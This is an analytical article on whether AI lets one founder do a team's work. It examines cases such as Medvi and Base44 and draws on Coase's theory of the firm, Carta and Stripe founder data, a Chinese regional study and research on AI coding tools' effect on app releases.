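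The best-known candidate so far, Medvi, does not qualify. Matthew Gallagher runs the company, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* says the New York Times presented it as a $1.8 billion company with two employees. The $1.8 billion was a full-year sales projection based on sales in early 2026. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* points out that the newspaper itself noted that Gallagher had hired a brother and used contractors, and that the company had no official valuation. Medvi also faces a class action over spam. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the US drug regulator had warned the company before the newspaper's profile appeared.

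Even a very high sale price for a tiny company would be weak evidence of productivity, because the price reflects the profits that buyers expect in future. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012. WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook agreed to pay up to $19 billion in 2014, or about $345 million per employee. Both deals came years before ChatGPT, and Facebook was paying mainly for the companies' users, not their employees' output.

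### Why companies hire people at all

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation of why firms exist and what limits their size. Buying a service on the market costs more than its price, because a business also has to find a supplier, negotiate and write a contract. An employer can avoid much of this by telling an employee what to do. But managing people gets harder as a firm grows, so the firm expands only until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

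AI lowers both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. It can compare freelancers and draft contracts, which helps a firm stay small, but it can also train new staff and track their work, which helps a firm grow. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, arguing that an invention makes firms smaller only if it cuts market costs by more than internal ones.

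Here are some invented monthly costs for a firm's bookkeeping. Each total is the contractor's fee or the employee's wage plus the owner's cost of arranging and checking the work:

| | Contractor | Part-time employee |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 + $400 = $1,400 | $900 + $400 = $1,300 |
| AI helps more with contractors | $1,000 + $100 = $1,100 | $900 + $300 = $1,200 |
| AI helps more with employees | $1,000 + $300 = $1,300 | $900 + $100 = $1,000 |

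The owner hires an employee in the first and last cases and a contractor in the middle one. Coase's theory therefore doesn't predict on its own that AI will make firms smaller.

People who expect one-person companies are thinking of another option, in which AI does the bookkeeping itself. If the software costs $50 and the owner's time costs $300, the total is lower than every figure in the table. But a large company can also use AI this way, so AI could reduce the number of employees in firms of every size without giving one-person firms any advantage over large ones.

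Many people who work alone hire contractors, so some of the output of "one person with AI" is other people's work. *Behind the Boom in Solopreneurship*, by the payroll company Gusto, reports that one in three solo business owners hired at least one contractor in 2024. Gusto's *Not So Solo* estimates that American businesses without employees pay contractors about $72 billion a year, an average of about $2,400 for each of roughly 30 million businesses. Gusto extrapolated the total from its own data, and its customers may use contractors more than most businesses do, because paying contractors is one reason to buy payroll software.

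### What happened at Base44

Base44 comes much closer than Medvi to showing that one person can replace a team. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Maor Shlomo spent four months building Base44, which lets people create software by telling a chatbot what they want. Within a month of its launch in February 2025, it had brought in nearly $1.5 million from subscriptions. In June the website company Wix bought it for $80 million.

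Shlomo recorded where his time went, then built AI agents to save time by sorting customer feedback, looking for design faults and testing new code. Another program turned each day's software changes into marketing posts. He also built a customer support bot but shut it down after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself to understand how people were using the product.

Nobody else was watching the servers at night, so Shlomo set an alarm for every two or three hours. One night this let him catch a crash within ten minutes instead of six hours. He sold Base44 to Wix because he lacked the consumer marketing skills to make it a global business, and Wix had spent years developing them.

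Shlomo was Base44's only founder, but the company had eight employees by the time of the sale, TechCrunch reported that June. It is therefore a good example of how far one person can take a product before hiring, but not of a company that never needed to hire.

Shlomo was also an unusual founder. He had already spent seven years building a data company with more than 100 employees, so he knew which jobs needed doing before he gave them to AI. And reporters write about Base44 because it succeeded. If AI doubled a solo founder's chance of such a sale from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, there would be twice as many such stories, but 99,998 of every 100,000 founders would still not make such a sale.

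iFeng's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article, describes two other solo founders with very different results. Troy Johnston in Florida used AI to write an app that helps people use their credit card benefits. It makes a profit of about $3,000 a month, and he worries that others could copy it as easily as he built it. Ben Broca, who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, has raised $30 million from investors. He has 10,000 paying customers and expects revenue of $10 million this year without any employees. But he lost money on many customers because of Anthropic's fees for handling their requests, and later switched to free Chinese models.

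At $10 million in revenue per worker, Broca would look extremely productive. But if a founder with that revenue spent $9 million on AI and other services, value added would be only $1 million. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that AI bills at lean start-ups can approach the salaries they replace. Unlike salaries, AI bills are easy to reduce when business is slow.

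Eggers also had business students try to build start-ups with AI agents. The agents did separate tasks well, but the students had to trust much of the work without being able to check it, because nobody in the room had specialist knowledge of every field. A small team can cover more of those gaps. In *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the two founders of TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards, say they earn about $1 million a month with 13 employees. One of them thinks that two and a half years earlier they would have needed more than 100. If that guess is right, the saving in staff is very large, but the founders still need employees.

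### Who is starting companies

Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reports a Nasdaq analysis which found that US applications for one-person businesses had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to hire had stayed largely flat. Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, finance and professional services. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but the rest of the growth came from other industries.

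A rise in business applications does not necessarily mean that more people are starting businesses. Michael Normyle, who wrote the Nasdaq article, told Interactive Brokers that the Census Bureau's figures come from filings with the tax authority. According to Axios, some of the increase seems to come from tax changes that led people who sell on Etsy and eBay to register. *The Age of the Solopreneur*, an analysis from Stripe, describes a similar effect in 2020, when a pandemic loan programme required little more than a tax number, so people applied for one without intending to start a business.

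The evidence on firms likely to hire is less consistent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Bank of America Institute figures showing that applications from such firms were 15.1% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, whereas Nasdaq found little change. A single month's figure can be misleading. So can the "likely to hire" label, because the Census Bureau assigns it using a model that considers the industry as well as the applicant's plans. A software founder who intends to use AI agents may count as a likely employer because software companies used to hire. Applications from people who explicitly planned to hire fell by 4.4%, which fits the Nasdaq analysis better.

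Solo founders have also become more common among start-ups that might seek investors. *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025) used data on tens of thousands of American companies from Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups. The share with a solo founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 30% in 2024 and 36.3% in the first half of 2025. The rise began before ChatGPT, but about half of it came after 2024, as AI coding agents were spreading. Carta partnered on the report with Solo Founders, an organisation that promotes founding companies alone.

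Solo founders hire sooner than founding teams do, which suggests that AI hasn't replaced the rest of the team. Walker and Shad found that a solo founder's first employee arrives a median of 399 days after incorporation, compared with 480 days for companies with several founders. Teams can probably wait longer because the founders share the work. Both groups now wait longer than they used to, which AI may partly explain. The medians presumably leave out companies that have never hired anyone, so they can't show how many founders stay alone for good.

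Investors still prefer teams. Solo founders started 30% of the companies founded in 2024 but received only 14.7% of the cash raised that year in funding rounds that set a share price. Some of that money went to companies founded earlier, when solo founders were rarer, so the preference is probably weaker than this comparison makes it look.

### Smaller firms in China, but hardly smaller teams

The study of new Chinese firms by Cai and colleagues is stronger evidence than these trends. It compared areas that differed in AI expertise rather than in access to AI. ChatGPT was officially unavailable throughout mainland China, although people could reach it indirectly or use Chinese alternatives.

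After ChatGPT's release, each area with AI patents gained about 7.7 small firms per quarter relative to other areas in the same city, while the number of new large firms fell. The increase was greatest in retail and business services. Areas with many patents outside AI had no comparable increase, so general inventiveness does not explain the result.

Founding teams shrank slightly. The average number of executives fell by 0.016 from a little over two, or one fewer executive for every 62 new firms. The number of shareholders fell by about one for every 47 firms. AI seems to have encouraged many more people to start small firms without leading many of them to do it alone. However, the study compares areas, so it would not detect any shrinking of teams that happened equally everywhere.

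It also leaves out China's individual business households, the legal form that many sole traders use, and measures a firm's size by its registered capital rather than its staff. In December 2023 China changed its company law to make owners of most companies pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders a reason to register less capital. This could explain part of the later shift from "large" firms to "small" ones, but not the increase in the total.

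### What solo founders earn

*Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) analysed companies incorporated through Stripe Atlas, an online service run by the payments company Stripe. In the second quarter of 2026, 63% of the new C corporations on Atlas had a solo founder. Investors usually prefer this type of American company. An increase in solo start-ups does not necessarily mean that more of them succeed.

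Solo start-ups' median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while in the top tenth it was 19% higher. Top founders now earn 61 times as much as the median founder in their first six months, up from about 34 times four years ago. The two percentage changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in a single year.

The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* reports that the number of solo businesses on Stripe with yearly revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, to several thousand. The number above $10 million nearly tripled. But even 10,000 businesses above $1 million would be only one for every 3,000 American businesses without employees, and some may not be American, since Stripe has customers in many other countries.

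Carey also found that solo start-ups earned more than teams at first, but by month 24 the top tenth of teams had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo founders. The gap remained after Carey accounted for investors' money. Among start-ups without outside investors, the gap was only 5% at the 99th percentile.

A company founded by a team can earn 53% more than a solo founder's company and still earn less per founder. If a solo founder's company earns $100,000 and a two-founder company earns $153,000, the two-founder company earns $76,500 per founder, and the solo founder's company earns 31% more than that. But Carey's comparison does not count employees, so the 53% lead could come from teams that hired more people. The comparison shows that teams build bigger companies without showing that each person in them produces more.

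The comparison also covers start-ups incorporated in 2022 and 2023 with at least two years of revenue data, so founders who gave up early may be missing. The founders it covers started before AI agents could do much of their work. Someone who starts alone today has better tools but also faces more competitors who use them.

The best solo founders differ from the rest largely in their customers. Nearly 30% of customers at start-ups in the top tenth returned the following month, compared with 8% at middling ones. The top founders sold to an average of ten countries in their first month, while the median founder sold to three. They were more likely to sell to other businesses and about twice as likely to sell a product built around AI. That last result concerns what a company sells, so it does not show how much the founder gained from using AI at work.

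### Crowding or weaker entrants

The median could fall because more start-ups are competing for the same customers. It could also fall without any founder earning less, if AI encourages people to start companies they would not have started before.

*Stripe data*, a web summary of the company's figures, reports that Atlas incorporations grew 41%. If 100 founders one year became 141 the next, and the 41 newcomers all earned less than the original 100, the median founder would rank 71st by revenue instead of roughly 50th. Median revenue would fall even though the original 100 earned as much as before.

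Weaker entrants cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the same example, the top tenth would grow from ten founders to 14 and include some who earned less than the original ten. That should lower its revenue, but on Atlas the top tenth's revenue rose by 19%. Either the best founders are earning more than their predecessors or some of the newcomers are very good. In its annual letter, Stripe describes a wider split between fast-growing and slow-growing businesses in 2025, which suggests that the gap is widening among other businesses as well as among solo founders.

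Comparing the revenue of new and older start-ups would help to separate the two explanations, but Carey does not do this. If crowding is the cause, new competitors should also take customers from companies founded in 2023 and 2024 and slow their growth. An influx of weaker founders would lower the median for new companies without affecting the older ones.

A lower median might hide a gain in productivity. For example, a founder who spent 400 hours on a start-up without AI and earned $2,000 in its first six months made $5 an hour. A founder who uses AI, spends 200 hours and earns 23% less, or $1,540, makes $7.70 an hour. Many newcomers may have full-time jobs and try an idea over a few weekends, but Stripe records only their revenue, not their hours.

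### Where the work still sticks

A solo founder should gain most from AI in software, where app stores offer some evidence on crowding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

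If twice as many apps attract the same total use, the average app gets half as much. Many of the new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover the good ones, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, a founder who can build an app in a week still has to persuade people to use it. The owner with five saved hours faced the same limit, because saving time with AI doesn't by itself bring in customers.

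Part of the gain disappears before an app reaches the store. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that finish whole tasks alone. Together, the tools had these effects:

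| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers might adopt AI just when they are about to start a busy project, which would exaggerate the effects. The researchers checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. Any remaining exaggeration would not easily explain why the effect shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product.

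Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. For a single step in which the two count equally, this gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. But if the founder also spends 25% more effort on testing, deciding what to release and talking to users, output reaches 1.53. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the full model has several steps, but the practical lesson for a solo founder is that once code is plentiful, an hour of the remaining human work is worth far more than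 an hour spent producing more code.

The limit may loosen as agents take over more of that work. Quartz (2026) notes that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so the study covers their early use, and some of the code may not have reached customers yet. The study also covers only public code, and its results for developers in general may not apply to solo founders.

A developer in a company often has to wait for a colleague to review each change, while a solo founder can release one the same evening. Releases may therefore rise by more than 30% for people who work alone. The founder's checking matters more, because any mistake the founder misses reaches customers.
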